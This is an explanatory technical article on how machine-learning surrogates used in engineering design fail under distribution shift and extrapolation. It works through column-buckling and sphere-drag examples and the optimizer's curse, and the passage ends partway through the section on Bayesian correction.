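# Distribution shift and extrapolation failures in machine-learning models used for engineering design

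## What are learned models used for in engineering design, and when is a design outside their data?

Engineering design is largely a search. An engineer proposes a shape or a set of dimensions, works out how it would perform, and changes it until it meets its targets. Working out the performance is usually the slow part. A car's drag, for example, is the sum of pressure and friction over its whole surface, so a computer has to solve the equations of fluid flow around the body to find it. A program that solves such equations in detail is called a high-fidelity solver. Two common kinds are computational fluid dynamics (CFD), for flows, and finite element analysis, for stresses and deformations. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* that a single CFD run for a car can take hours, and that design engineers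 go through hundreds of shapes before settling on one.

A surrogate model is a learned model that approximates the output of a solver or physical experiment in much less time. The car surrogates that Nerrise and colleagues studied return the pressure and flow around a vehicle in milliseconds to seconds. But a surrogate first needs solved examples to learn from, and these can take a lot of computation to produce. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026), one simulation takes about 96 core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour), so the dataset of 1,295 designs represents roughly 124,000 core hours.

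A surrogate model returns a prediction for any design in the right input format, including designs unlike any in its training data. Its predictions for those designs can be badly wrong but still look plausible.

### The design loop

The input to a surrogate can be a short list of parameters, such as plate thickness and hole diameter, or the geometry itself. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) describes older statistical surrogates, such as fitted polynomials and Kriging (which predicts a value from nearby samples, weighted by how strongly they correlate with the new point), as effective when a design has few variables and the simulation budget is small. They scale poorly as shapes grow more complex. Deep neural networks take richer descriptions, such as images, clouds of surface points, or the meshes that solvers use. Describing a car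 body with 10,000 surface points takes 30,000 coordinates.

With a surrogate in place, the design loop usually runs like this:

1. Choose a first set of designs and run the solver on each.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Let an optimiser, a program that looks for the best-scoring input, search the surrogate's predictions.
4. Run the solver on the most promising designs, add the results to the data, and refit.

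Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the design is good enough or the budget runs out. Some teams skip step 4 and search with a model they trained once on a fixed dataset. In this approach, called offline optimisation, no new simulations correct the model during the search.

A surrogate predicts a design's performance. A generative model produces designs, and engineers can train one to produce a geometry from a desired performance. *GLUE* (2025), a study of aircraft-like systems with several interacting parts, lists this fast inverse design among the advantages of generative models over surrogates. The two kinds of model have to be evaluated differently. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) compared 66 models on engineering datasets. It scored predictors on the accuracy of the predicted quantities and generators on the fidelity and validity of the shapes, and never ranked one kind against the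 other. A generated bracket may be ugly or impossible to make, but it has no error in the sense that a predicted stress does. Engineers still have to evaluate it with a predictor, solver or test.

In practice, surrogates and generative models are often used together. *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that score candidates inside an optimiser from surrogates that supply performance information to a generative model. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* takes the second approach, using surrogates both to produce extra labelled examples for the generators' training set and to check the generators' output. This is efficient, but if a surrogate is wrong about some family of designs, the generator learns from wrong labels and the check repeats the mistake.

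### Training distribution and the two kinds of shift

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training designs and conditions come from. Engineers largely choose it themselves, by setting limits on each dimension and spreading their simulations between them. DrivAerML, a public dataset that Nerrise and colleagues used to train their surrogates, holds 500 simulations of one notchback car (a saloon with a separate boot) in which 16 shape parameters vary. That is more than the usual training set for an industrial surrogate, which Lee and colleagues put at tens to a few hundred simulations.

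Developers measure a surrogate's accuracy with a held-out test, in which they keep some of the data back from training and measure the error on it. The study whose simulations take 96 core hours each trained its surrogates on 1,000 designs, tested them on the other 295, and concluded from the errors that they were a reliable stand-in for the full simulation. That conclusion is fair for designs distributed like those 1,295. But because the test designs come from the same dataset as the training designs, the test cannot show how the surrogates behave on designs outside that distribution, which a generator or optimiser may produce.

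Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the cases it is later used on. It has two forms, which need different remedies.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, a team might train a surrogate on notchbacks and then apply it to estate cars, with the same solver and settings throughout. The correct output for any given shape does not change, but the training data contain no estate cars.

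In relation shift, the same input has a different output. For example, public datasets of car aerodynamics compute flow in different ways. DrivAerML simulates the large turbulent eddies over time and averages the result, on a mesh of about 160 million cells. DrivAerNet++ computes a steady flow with a simpler turbulence model, on about 24 million cells. The two procedures produce different pressure fields for the same notchback, so a surrogate that perfectly reproduces the DrivAerML result will be wrong by the standard of DrivAerNet++, even on a familiar shape.

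Whether a change is a covariate shift or a relation shift can depend on the model's inputs. DrivAerML uses an air speed of 38.9 m/s, and DrivAerNet++ uses 30 m/s. If a surrogate takes speed as an input, a new speed is a covariate shift. If it takes only the shape, the same shape has a different answer at the new speed, which is a relation shift.

Nerrise and colleagues prove a bound that keeps the two apart. In simplified notation it reads:

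|R_target − R_source| ≤ L · D + δ

R_source is the model's average error on the simulations it was trained on, and R_target is its average error on the new cases. The method weights R_source towards shapes that resemble the new ones. D measures how far apart the two collections of shapes are. For a pair of shapes, the distance is the average gap between each surface point on one body and the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions. L is a constant that limits how quickly the expected error can change as the shape changes. δ is the upper limit on how much the expected error for the same shape can differ between the two sets of simulations. It covers differences in solver, mesh, turbulence model and operating conditions.

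If the solver and conditions stay the same, δ is zero and only unfamiliar geometry can cause a gap. If either changes, δ remains even when the shapes are identical and D is zero. Adding more varied shapes to the training set therefore does not reduce δ, and a surrogate can fail on a car that closely resembles its training cars. The bound gives only an upper limit on the gap. Estimating L or δ requires simulating the new cases, which the team was hoping to avoid, so the formula is better for explaining a failure than for predicting its size.

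### Three meanings of "outside the data"

Extrapolation is prediction for an input outside the region that the training data cover. People disagree about what "cover" means, and three definitions are common.

The simplest test counts a design as inside the data if each of its variables lies between the smallest and largest values in the training data. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, found that the vast majority of earlier work on optimising with learned models relied on limits of this kind. These limits work well when the samples densely fill the whole box between them, but often the samples do not. Records from a running plant cluster around its normal operating conditions. Simulations sometimes crash, which leaves a hole in the data if the failures bunch together. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Function Prediction at One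 Inaccessible Point Using Converging Lines*, mention a helicopter-blade study in which 16 of 500 runs failed.

A stricter answer uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, x = w₁x₁ + … + w_Nx_N, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With a single variable, the hull is just the range. With several, it cuts off the empty corners of the box but still includes any holes and gaps in the data. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore treat being inside the hull as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy prediction. When they detect holes or separate clusters in the data, they replace the hull with a learned boundary that can bend around them. Later work has continued to adjust the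 hull; *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), for instance, builds it around the inputs and the model's output together.

The third definition is based on the training distribution rather than the particular sample drawn from it. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it can produce points. In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) treat test cases outside the support of the training distribution as extrapolation, and they note that this is not fully compatible with the hull definition.

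A small invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a firm has simulated two families of floor beams: joists with spans of 2 to 4 m and depths of 100 to 200 mm, and main girders with spans of 8 to 10 m and depths of 400 to 500 mm. Within each family, the samples densely cover the combinations of span and depth.

| New beam | Inside the range? | Inside the hull? | Inside the support? |
|---|---|---|---|
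| 3 m span, 150 mm deep | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 m span, 300 mm deep | yes | yes | no |
| 9 m span, 120 mm deep | yes | no | no |
| 12 m span, 600 mm deep | no | no | no |

The 9 m beam is as long as a girder but as thin as a joist, so it would sag badly. It is the worrying case because it still passes a check on each variable's range.

A design can be inside the support but outside the hull of the samples, because a finite sample never quite reaches the edges of its own distribution. A beam of 9.99 m and 499 mm, for example, belongs to the second family but probably lies outside the hull. The support is therefore not always the strictest of the three tests in the table. It also can't be observed. A team that drew its designs uniformly between fixed limits knows the support, but a team with historical data has to guess it. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the support is all of space,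 so no design is ever outside it. This is one reason to prefer the looser term out-of-distribution (OOD), which describes an input that the training distribution would produce rarely or never.

### Why almost every new point lies outside the hull

When a design has many variables, new designs usually fall outside the convex hull of the training data, even if they come from exactly the same distribution. With only two variables, a design outside the hull looks like an outlier.

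A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if it is further out than every training point in some direction. With one variable there are only two directions, up and down. With a hundred variables, any weighted combination of them defines a direction, and a new point will almost certainly be further out than all the training points in at least one. Volume also concentrates near the edges as the number of dimensions grows. The outer layer of a square, a twentieth of its width on each side, holds 19% of its area. In a 16-dimensional cube the same layer holds 81% of the volume, and in a 100-dimensional cube practically all of it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that nearly every point is therefore close to an edge, in arguing that generalisation in high dimensions requires extrapolation.

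Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They used three standard image collections, with 50,000 to a million training images each, reduced every image to 512 numbers in three ways, and picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 81 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull. With 20 it was 12 to 52%, and with 30 it was 0 to 22%. Adding data helps little, because the sample needed to keep new points inside the hull must grow at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, and faster still for Gaussian data, as *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) derives.

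Engineering datasets are far smaller than these image collections, and a full geometry often has more coordinates than the dataset has designs. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more dimensions than samples, the convex hull of the data is flat within a much larger space, so a new point almost never lands on it. For example, a dataset of 500 cars with 30,000 coordinates each has 60 times as many dimensions as samples.

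Balestriero and colleagues concluded that knowing a point is outside the hull does little to predict whether a model will be right about it, because image classifiers work very well on test images and nearly all of those images lie outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted that the images lie outside the hull but disputed what this implies. If training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours is outside the polygon that joins them, although anyone measuring along the circle would call it interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot took the last internal layer of several small image classifiers, 128 numbers wide, and compressed it with a second network. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed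 space.

Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compressing data can make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and showed that common methods for reducing data to two dimensions place many of them in the interior. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is more convincing than a two-dimensional picture because it at least preserved what the classifier needed. His other finding, that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, is probably more useful to an engineer. Both papers are about image classification, not the prediction of stresses or flows, so this finding is only a lead for engineering. Both support the narrower point that being outside the hull of the raw inputs is, by itself, poor evidence of a large error.

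The dispute has a counterpart in design. A new notchback built from the same 16 parameters as DrivAerML may fall well among the training cars when described by those parameters, but outside their hull when described by surface coordinates. Any claim that a design is "outside the data" therefore has to specify which description it uses. The geometric definitions also don't involve error. A model's domain of validity, or applicability domain, is the stated range of inputs within which someone has shown its error to be acceptable. Schweidtmann and colleagues instead use "validity domain" for the region where training data are dense enough, which is a reasonable proxy for that range but doesn't demonstrate anything about error.

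### Errors on the safe side and on the unsafe side

Whether a model's error is acceptable depends on the direction of the error and on the safety requirement, a stated limit that the design must meet, such as a maximum stress or a minimum margin. A steel column under compression is simple enough to show this with exact numbers.

The steel has a stiffness E of 200 GPa (200,000 MPa) and a yield stress, at which it starts to deform permanently, of 250 MPa. The model has one input, the slenderness λ, which is the column's effective length divided by the radius of gyration of its cross-section (a measure of how far the material lies from the centre). A stubby column has a low λ and a spindly one a high λ. The output is the failure stress, the load per unit of area at which the column gives way. Two textbook formulas serve as the truth:

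- up to λ of about 126, Johnson's formula: failure stress = 250 (1 − 250λ² / (4π²E)), with E in MPa
- beyond that, Euler's formula: failure stress = π²E / λ²

At the changeover, both curves give 125 MPa, half the yield stress, and have the same slope. The training data cover λ from 20 to 80, where the failure stress falls from 247 to 199 MPa. With one variable and evenly spread samples, the three definitions of "outside" agree, and a column with λ of 100 is outside by all of them.

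Suppose the column carries 140 MPa in service and needs a safety factor of 1.5, so its failure stress must be at least 210 MPa. Suppose also that the model can be wrong by 10% in either direction for two columns within the training range.

| λ | True failure stress | Prediction 10% too low | Prediction 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 230 MPa, meets the requirement | 207 MPa: a sound column rejected | 253 MPa: a sound column accepted |
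| 80 | 199 MPa, falls short | 179 MPa: a weak column rejected | 219 MPa: a weak column accepted |

An underestimate of strength is a conservative error. At worst, it wastes steel because the engineer thickens a column that was already strong enough. An overestimate is a non-conservative error because it makes the design look safer than it is. A 10% overestimate does no harm for the column with λ of 50, which really is strong enough. For the column with λ of 80, it would put a weak column into a building, as would an overestimate of little more than 5%. An unsafe output is a non-conservative error large enough to breach the safety requirement, which here means a prediction of at least 210 MPa for a column whose true failure stress is below 210 MPa.

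It is dangerous to overestimate a part's strength, or to underestimate the stress in a loaded bracket or the peak temperature of a battery. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?*, like much of the field, reports mean absolute error, which ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low and averages over all designs, whether or not they are near the limit. Two surrogates with the same mean absolute error could therefore differ greatly in how often they pass a weak design.

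Beyond the training data, the column's true failure stress keeps falling, to 125 MPa at λ = 126 and 88 MPa at λ = 150. Under this requirement, every column with λ above about 71 is too weak, so the model would be wrong to accept any column more slender than those in its training data.

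## What does a model predict once it leaves its data?

The training columns in the last example have a slenderness λ between 20 and 80. For λ = 150, the prediction of a surrogate fitted to these columns depends mostly on what kind of function the surrogate is, because training corrects the function only where there are examples. Outside that range, neural networks, trees, Gaussian processes and polynomials extrapolate differently because they are constructed differently.

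### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. With one input, the graph of a ReLU network's output is a series of connected straight segments. Training adjusts where the segments meet so that the graph follows the data. Past the last example, there are no data to fit with another bend, so the last segment usually continues in a straight line.

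In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that along any straight path out from the origin, a ReLU network eventually enters a region where it is exactly linear, and never leaves it. A ReLU classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Because the scores eventually change linearly with distance, in almost every direction the gap between the top score and the others keeps widening and the network's confidence approaches 100%. A network that sorts candidate designs into "buildable" and "not buildable" can therefore become more confident as designs become less like its training data. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

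"Eventually" could mean very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how quickly the straight line sets in. Take a two-layer ReLU network f that gradient descent has fitted by minimising squared error. Pick a direction v, and move a distance t along it from the origin to the point x₀ = tv. Then for any further step h > 0 in the same direction,

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β_v · h as t → ∞

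where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns in infinitesimally small steps. No real network is like that. But Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted their predictions outside the data almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), often from close to the edge of the data. The networks accordingly failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

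The theorem gives the shape of the prediction but does not guarantee that the slope is correct. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, fitted networks to 20 readings of a foundation's settlement in the first two years after loading. The true settlement was 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) mm after t years, which is 63 mm at year two and 99.3 mm at year ten. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm for year ten. A straight line continuing the true curve's slope at year two, 18 mm a year, would have reached only about 210 mm, so the network's last segment was much too steep as well as straight.

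Networks with tanh and sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, predicted 60 to 61 mm for year ten. This error is non-conservative because it would lead an engineer to think the building had stopped sinking. All three networks had fitted the two years of readings to within about 2 to 3 mm, and the fit gave no reason to prefer one forecast over another.

Many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU, which is standard in transformers (the architecture behind large language models). A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises in a nearly straight line on the other. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that a GELU network usually follows a sloping straight line in both directions far from its data. They trained a network with 64 GELU units on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Far to the right 34 units were active, and far to the left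 the other 30 were, so the curve became a straight line at each end, with a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Both ends were sloped in 14 of 15 networks with between 4 and 128 units. These are measurements on a one-variable problem rather than a proof, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the particular target. Close to the data, the GELU network followed the parabola better than ReLU or sigmoid networks did.

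Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks that predict an unbounded quantity and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. They cite earlier work by Kang and others, who found that as inputs differ more from the training data, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards a constant close to the best single guess for the whole training set. A large surrogate that takes a full car geometry may well do this instead of extrapolating linearly. An average-looking drag value is harder to spot as an error than an absurd one.

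### Trees, Gaussian processes and polynomials

A decision tree splits the inputs at thresholds, such as "is λ above 74?", and gives each final group, or leaf, a single value. Every column beyond the last threshold lands in the same leaf, so the prediction is constant there. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so its output always lies within the range of the training outputs, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. A forest trained on failure stresses between 199 and 247 MPa cannot predict 88 MPa for any input.

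A Gaussian process, the model behind Kriging, starts from a prior mean m(x), which is its default prediction before any data and is often just a constant. It then corrects this default using the training points x₁ to x_N:

prediction at x = m(x) + a₁k(x, x₁) + … + a_N k(x, x_N)

The kernel k measures how strongly the output at one point correlates with the output at another, and fitting sets the weights a. With the usual kernels, the correlation fades to zero over a distance called the length scale. The corrections fade with it, and far from the data the prediction returns to m(x). *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) writes out this limit. The stated uncertainty grows along the way, but this alone doesn't establish how far an engineer can rely on it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests changing this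 behaviour with either a kernel whose correlations fade more slowly, which delays the return to m(x), or a polynomial prior mean, which keeps the prediction growing.

Polynomials grow without bound because their highest power eventually dominates. The higher the power, the faster a small error inside the data range can grow outside it. A cubic that stays within 1 MPa of the true column curve over the training range, λ = 20 to 80, can be off by 138 MPa from the continued parabola at λ = 150. Its error in MPa could be 4u³ − 3u, where u = (λ − 50)/30. This error never exceeds 1 MPa in size over the training range, where u runs from −1 to 1, but it reaches 138 MPa at λ = 150, where u is 10/3. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect in networks with a quadratic activation. Two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking the layers produces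 higher powers.

### Four predictions for one slender column

With its numbers filled in, Johnson's formula for the training range is

failure stress = 250 − 0.00792λ²

which gives 199.3 MPa at λ = 80, with a slope there of −2 × 0.00792 × 80 = −1.267 MPa per unit of λ. The true value at λ = 150, from Euler's formula, is 87.7 MPa.

For the Gaussian process, we also need the average training output. If λ is spread evenly from 20 to 80, the average of λ² is (80³ − 20³) / (3 × 60) = 2,800.

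| Model | Beyond λ = 80 it… | Arithmetic | Prediction at λ = 150 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | holds its last value | 250 − 0.00792 × 80² | 199 MPa | 127% too high |
| ReLU network | continues the boundary slope | 199.3 − 1.267 × 70 | 111 MPa | 26% too high |
| Gaussian process | returns to the training average | 250 − 0.00792 × 2,800 | 228 MPa | 160% too high |
| Exact quadratic | continues the parabola | 250 − 0.00792 × 150² | 72 MPa | 18% too low |

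These figures assume that the data are dense and free of noise, and that the two textbook formulas are exactly true. They also assume that the tree's last leaf is very narrow (a leaf covering λ from 75 to 80 would predict 202 MPa) and that the quadratic has recovered Johnson's formula perfectly. The network's last segment is assumed to have exactly the slope of the true curve, which favors the network, as the settlement example shows. The Gaussian process is assumed to have a constant prior mean equal to the training average, with λ = 150 many length scales from the data. The assumption about length scales is the weakest, because fitting so smooth a curve tends to produce a long length scale, and the model would then follow the curve for some distance before returning to the prior mean.

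All four models fit the training range closely, but three overestimate the strength of the slender column. The harm depends on the load. Under the earlier requirement of 210 MPa, only the Gaussian process would pass the column. If the column carries 100 MPa in service and needs a safety factor of 1.5, the threshold is 150 MPa, and the tree also passes it, even though the column would buckle under that service load. At a service load of 70 MPa, the threshold is 105 MPa, and the network also passes the column, whose real safety factor is 1.25.

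The direction of the error can also change with distance, so a surrogate that errs on the safe side just outside its data may not do so further out. The network's straight line crosses the true curve near λ = 197 and underestimates strength after that. The quadratic reaches zero at about λ = 178 and then predicts negative strengths.

The same patterns appear in benchmark data. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models on simulated buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25% and used them to predict the heating load at 40%. The observed average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the same value they had learned at 25%. A group of five ReLU networks continued the trend to 24.5, while a Gaussian process reversed it and predicted 21.9. All the predictions were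 too low, so a heating system sized from any of them would be too small.

Linear extrapolation does not always beat constant extrapolation. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest did worst of four methods under every shift. But across the seven engineering datasets of Lawal and colleagues, three tree-based models had the lowest average error under the most severe shifts, and two kinds of neural network had the highest. A constant prediction at least cannot grow without bound. Which kind of extrapolation has the smaller error depends on the true curve beyond the training range, where the team usually has no data.

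### Why data from one regime do not determine another

The quadratic in the column example is exactly right up to λ = 126. An engineer who checked it at λ = 100 and 120, both well outside the training data, would find no error and might reasonably trust it at 150. The quadratic is wrong there because a column that slender fails in a way that no column in the training data did. In a stockier column, part of the steel yields as the column gives way, so its strength depends on the yield stress. A slender column bows sideways while the steel is still elastic, so its strength, given by Euler's formula, depends only on stiffness and slenderness.

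Extrapolation fails in design mainly because data do not determine the curve outside the range they cover. Infinitely many curves fit the data between λ = 20 and 80 but differ beyond that range. Testing another thousand columns within the range would pin down the curve more precisely there, but not beyond it. Which of these curves the model follows therefore depends on how it was built rather than on the properties of steel.

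Air flow over a wing has a similar break. As a wing tilts up into the oncoming air, lift increases until the flow separates from the upper surface. Lift then stops increasing and usually falls, which is called stall. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), a dataset of simulated aircraft in landing and take-off configurations, includes a test built around stall. For each of 180 geometries, it marks stall at the first angle where the lift curve stops rising. The 1,077 cases before stall are for training and validation, and the 723 from stall onwards are for testing. Because lift rises with tilt in all the training cases, a model could learn that trend perfectly and still predict the wrong sign for the change in lift after stall.

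Up to a point, a hotter surface boils water faster and sheds more heat. Past that point, a film of vapour insulates the surface and the heat flow drops. A cooling model trained only on data from below that point would predict that a hotter surface keeps shedding more heat, even at temperatures where a real surface may overheat.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) formally analyses extrapolation in models that learn how a system evolves over time. Some systems, such as a driven pendulum, can settle into different long-term behaviours depending on where they start. The set of starting states that lead to one behaviour is its basin. If a learned model misses one of the behaviours, its error over the whole range of states is proportional to the size of that behaviour's basin. The paper also proves that general-purpose deep learning,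 without suitable built-in structure, will generally not learn a model that works in unobserved basins. A single long recording can be enough to model a system with one long-term behaviour, but if the system has two, the recording may contain no information about the second.

The direct remedy is to train on data from the missing regime. *Solving all laminar flows around airfoils all-at-once* (2025) compared three surrogates of slow flow around a wing section. Two were accurate within the range of angles they had trained on but made large errors outside it. The third was accurate throughout because it had trained on a wider range that included those angles.

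### When extrapolation works

Extrapolation can succeed if the true relation has the same shape as the model's predictions outside the data, which for ReLU networks is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same idealised conditions as before, a network's predictions converge everywhere to a linear target as the number of samples grows, if the training distribution covers a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. Teams usually subtract the average from each input before training, which puts the origin at the average design, so in practice the training designs need to lie in every direction from that average. In the paper's experiments, the error became much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs were only positive or only negative. For example, if every training bracket is 5 mm thick, the network can't learn the effect of thickness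 from them, however much their length and width vary.

Some engineering relations are close to linear. The deflection of an elastic beam is proportional to its load, so a network trained on light loads may predict deflection accurately under heavier ones until the metal yields.

If the relation is curved, a team can give the model an input that makes it linear. In *Extrapolating from neural network models*, Pastore and Carnini (2020) trained a small ReLU network on y = x² between 0 and 1, and its predictions beyond 1 followed a straight line. When they supplied x² as an extra input, the same network predicted far more accurately between 1 and 2. They warn that irrelevant inputs can make predictions worse.

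In the column example, λ² is the natural extra input because Johnson's formula is linear in it. A network that used only λ² would extrapolate perfectly to λ = 126 and then go wrong in the same way as the quadratic. The team could instead supply 1/λ², in which Euler's formula is linear. That input is right for slender columns, but the training data include only stockier ones. Continuing the boundary slope in 1/λ² gives 163 MPa at λ = 150, which is further from the truth than the 111 MPa from plain λ. An input that matches the physics of one regime helps only if the model can learn from the data how the output depends on it in that regime.

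A model can also include a whole formula. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) built the prior mean from a known formula for nuclear masses, and it followed the trend reasonably well outside the training data. Comparisons with unstructured neural networks used as the prior mean showed that the function's structure mattered much more than its number of parameters.

But a network with the right family of functions can still fail to extrapolate. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) tested networks with periodic activations on repeating signals, and the networks consistently failed to continue the signals. Training often raised the frequencies and used the waves as nearly straight segments to join the data points, which fits the data but loses the period.

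A model trained to satisfy physical equations can also fail outside the range where they were imposed. Training penalizes a physics-informed neural network when its output violates a governing equation at a set of sampled points. Kumar trained one on a damped oscillation, imposing the equation over the first second. The network was accurate for that second, then drifted, and no longer reproduced the oscillation by the two-second mark.

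Dimensionless variables help in another way, by showing that a design which looks new is really a scaled version of a familiar one. For a smooth sphere in a steady, fairly slow air flow, the drag coefficient (drag force divided by the frontal area and by half the air density times the speed squared) depends only on the Reynolds number:

Re = speed × diameter / ν

where ν, the kinematic viscosity, is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s for air. Suppose the training spheres are 2 to 5 cm across, in air moving at 10 to 40 m/s. Their Reynolds numbers run from 0.02 × 10 / ν ≈ 13,000 to 0.05 × 40 / ν ≈ 133,000. A new sphere is 50 cm across, in air at 2 m/s. It is ten times the size of the largest training sphere, and the air is slower than in any training run. But its Reynolds number is 0.5 × 2 / ν ≈ 67,000, the same as for a 5 cm sphere at 20 m/s. The drag coefficient is therefore the same, about 0.5, and so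 is the drag force, about 0.24 N. A surrogate that takes diameter and speed as separate inputs has to extrapolate to reach this answer, while one that takes the Reynolds number has to interpolate.

In air at 20 m/s, the 50 cm sphere has a Reynolds number of about 670,000, five times the highest in the data. At around 300,000, the thin layer of air next to a smooth sphere turns turbulent and stays attached to the surface for longer, and the drag coefficient drops from about 0.5 to 0.2 or less. The training data don't include this drop. A model that keeps the drag coefficient at 0.5 would overestimate the force by a factor of at least 2.5. This would add a safety margin to a mast that has to hold the sphere up, but a device that relies on drag to slow down would brake less than predicted.

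The slenderness λ is dimensionless. A column twice as long and twice as thick has the same λ, so the column surrogate can handle sizes far from those in its data. It still failed at λ = 150, because rescaling a slender column does not make it stocky.

An engineer who knows both column formulas could get the right answer from the same training data. The training curve starts at the yield stress, 250 MPa, and its coefficient, 0.00792, equals 250² / (4π²E), so the stiffness E is 200,000 MPa. Euler's formula then gives 88 MPa at λ = 150, without any tests of slender columns. The engineer can calculate the stiffness from the data but must already know that slender columns buckle elastically.

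## Why does optimisation lead to designs the model gets wrong?

An optimiser selects designs because the surrogate model predicts they will perform well, which favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. The selected design therefore tends to perform worse than predicted, even if the surrogate is right on average and every candidate resembles its training data. A held-out test does not measure this bias because its designs were not selected for their predictions. The search can also move into regions without training data, where extrapolation adds further error.

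### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a team has 1,000 designs, all with a true performance of 100 on a scale where higher is better. The surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Across all the designs, the predictions average almost exactly 100. But the team picks the design with the highest prediction, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The expected prediction for the chosen design is therefore 100 + 3.24 × 5, or about 116, although its true performance is 100.

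| Designs compared | Best draw, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 107.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 116.2 | 100 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about business decisions where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

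The errors don't have to be independent or normal. If each prediction sᵢ is right on average for its design, whose true value is yᵢ, then

E[max sᵢ] ≥ max E[sᵢ] = max yᵢ

so the best prediction is, on average, at least as high as the best true value. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses to derive the same bias for decisions fitted directly to data. Correlation does change the size of the effect. Similar designs tend to have similar errors, so a thousand small variations on one bracket give the search far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find a lucky prediction.

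Real differences between designs also weaken the curse, because the best design can then rank first without a large overestimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values Δ apart and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment was 0.85 at Δ = 0 and 0.54 at Δ = 1. At Δ = 2 it was still 0.21, even though the analyst picked the best option 92% of the time. The figures for Δ = 1 and Δ = 2 come from a correction Smith and Winkler issued in 2007; they had originally reported 0.22 at Δ = 1.

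Suppose that the true values of the 1,000 designs also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 around 100. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07, and the highest prediction is expected to be about 122.9. The design with that prediction has a true value of about 111.5 on average, while the best design in the set has a true value of about 116.2. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) distinguishes over-prediction, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the truth (here 11.4), from regret, the performance lost by not choosing the truly best design (here 4.7). The search still did better than a random pick, which would have averaged 100, but it delivered only half of the predicted gain. In the first example, the regret was zero and the over-prediction was 16. Over-prediction is the dangerous error for a safety requirement, while regret is mostly a commercial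 matter.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand. With normal distributions it is

corrected value = m + (s − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

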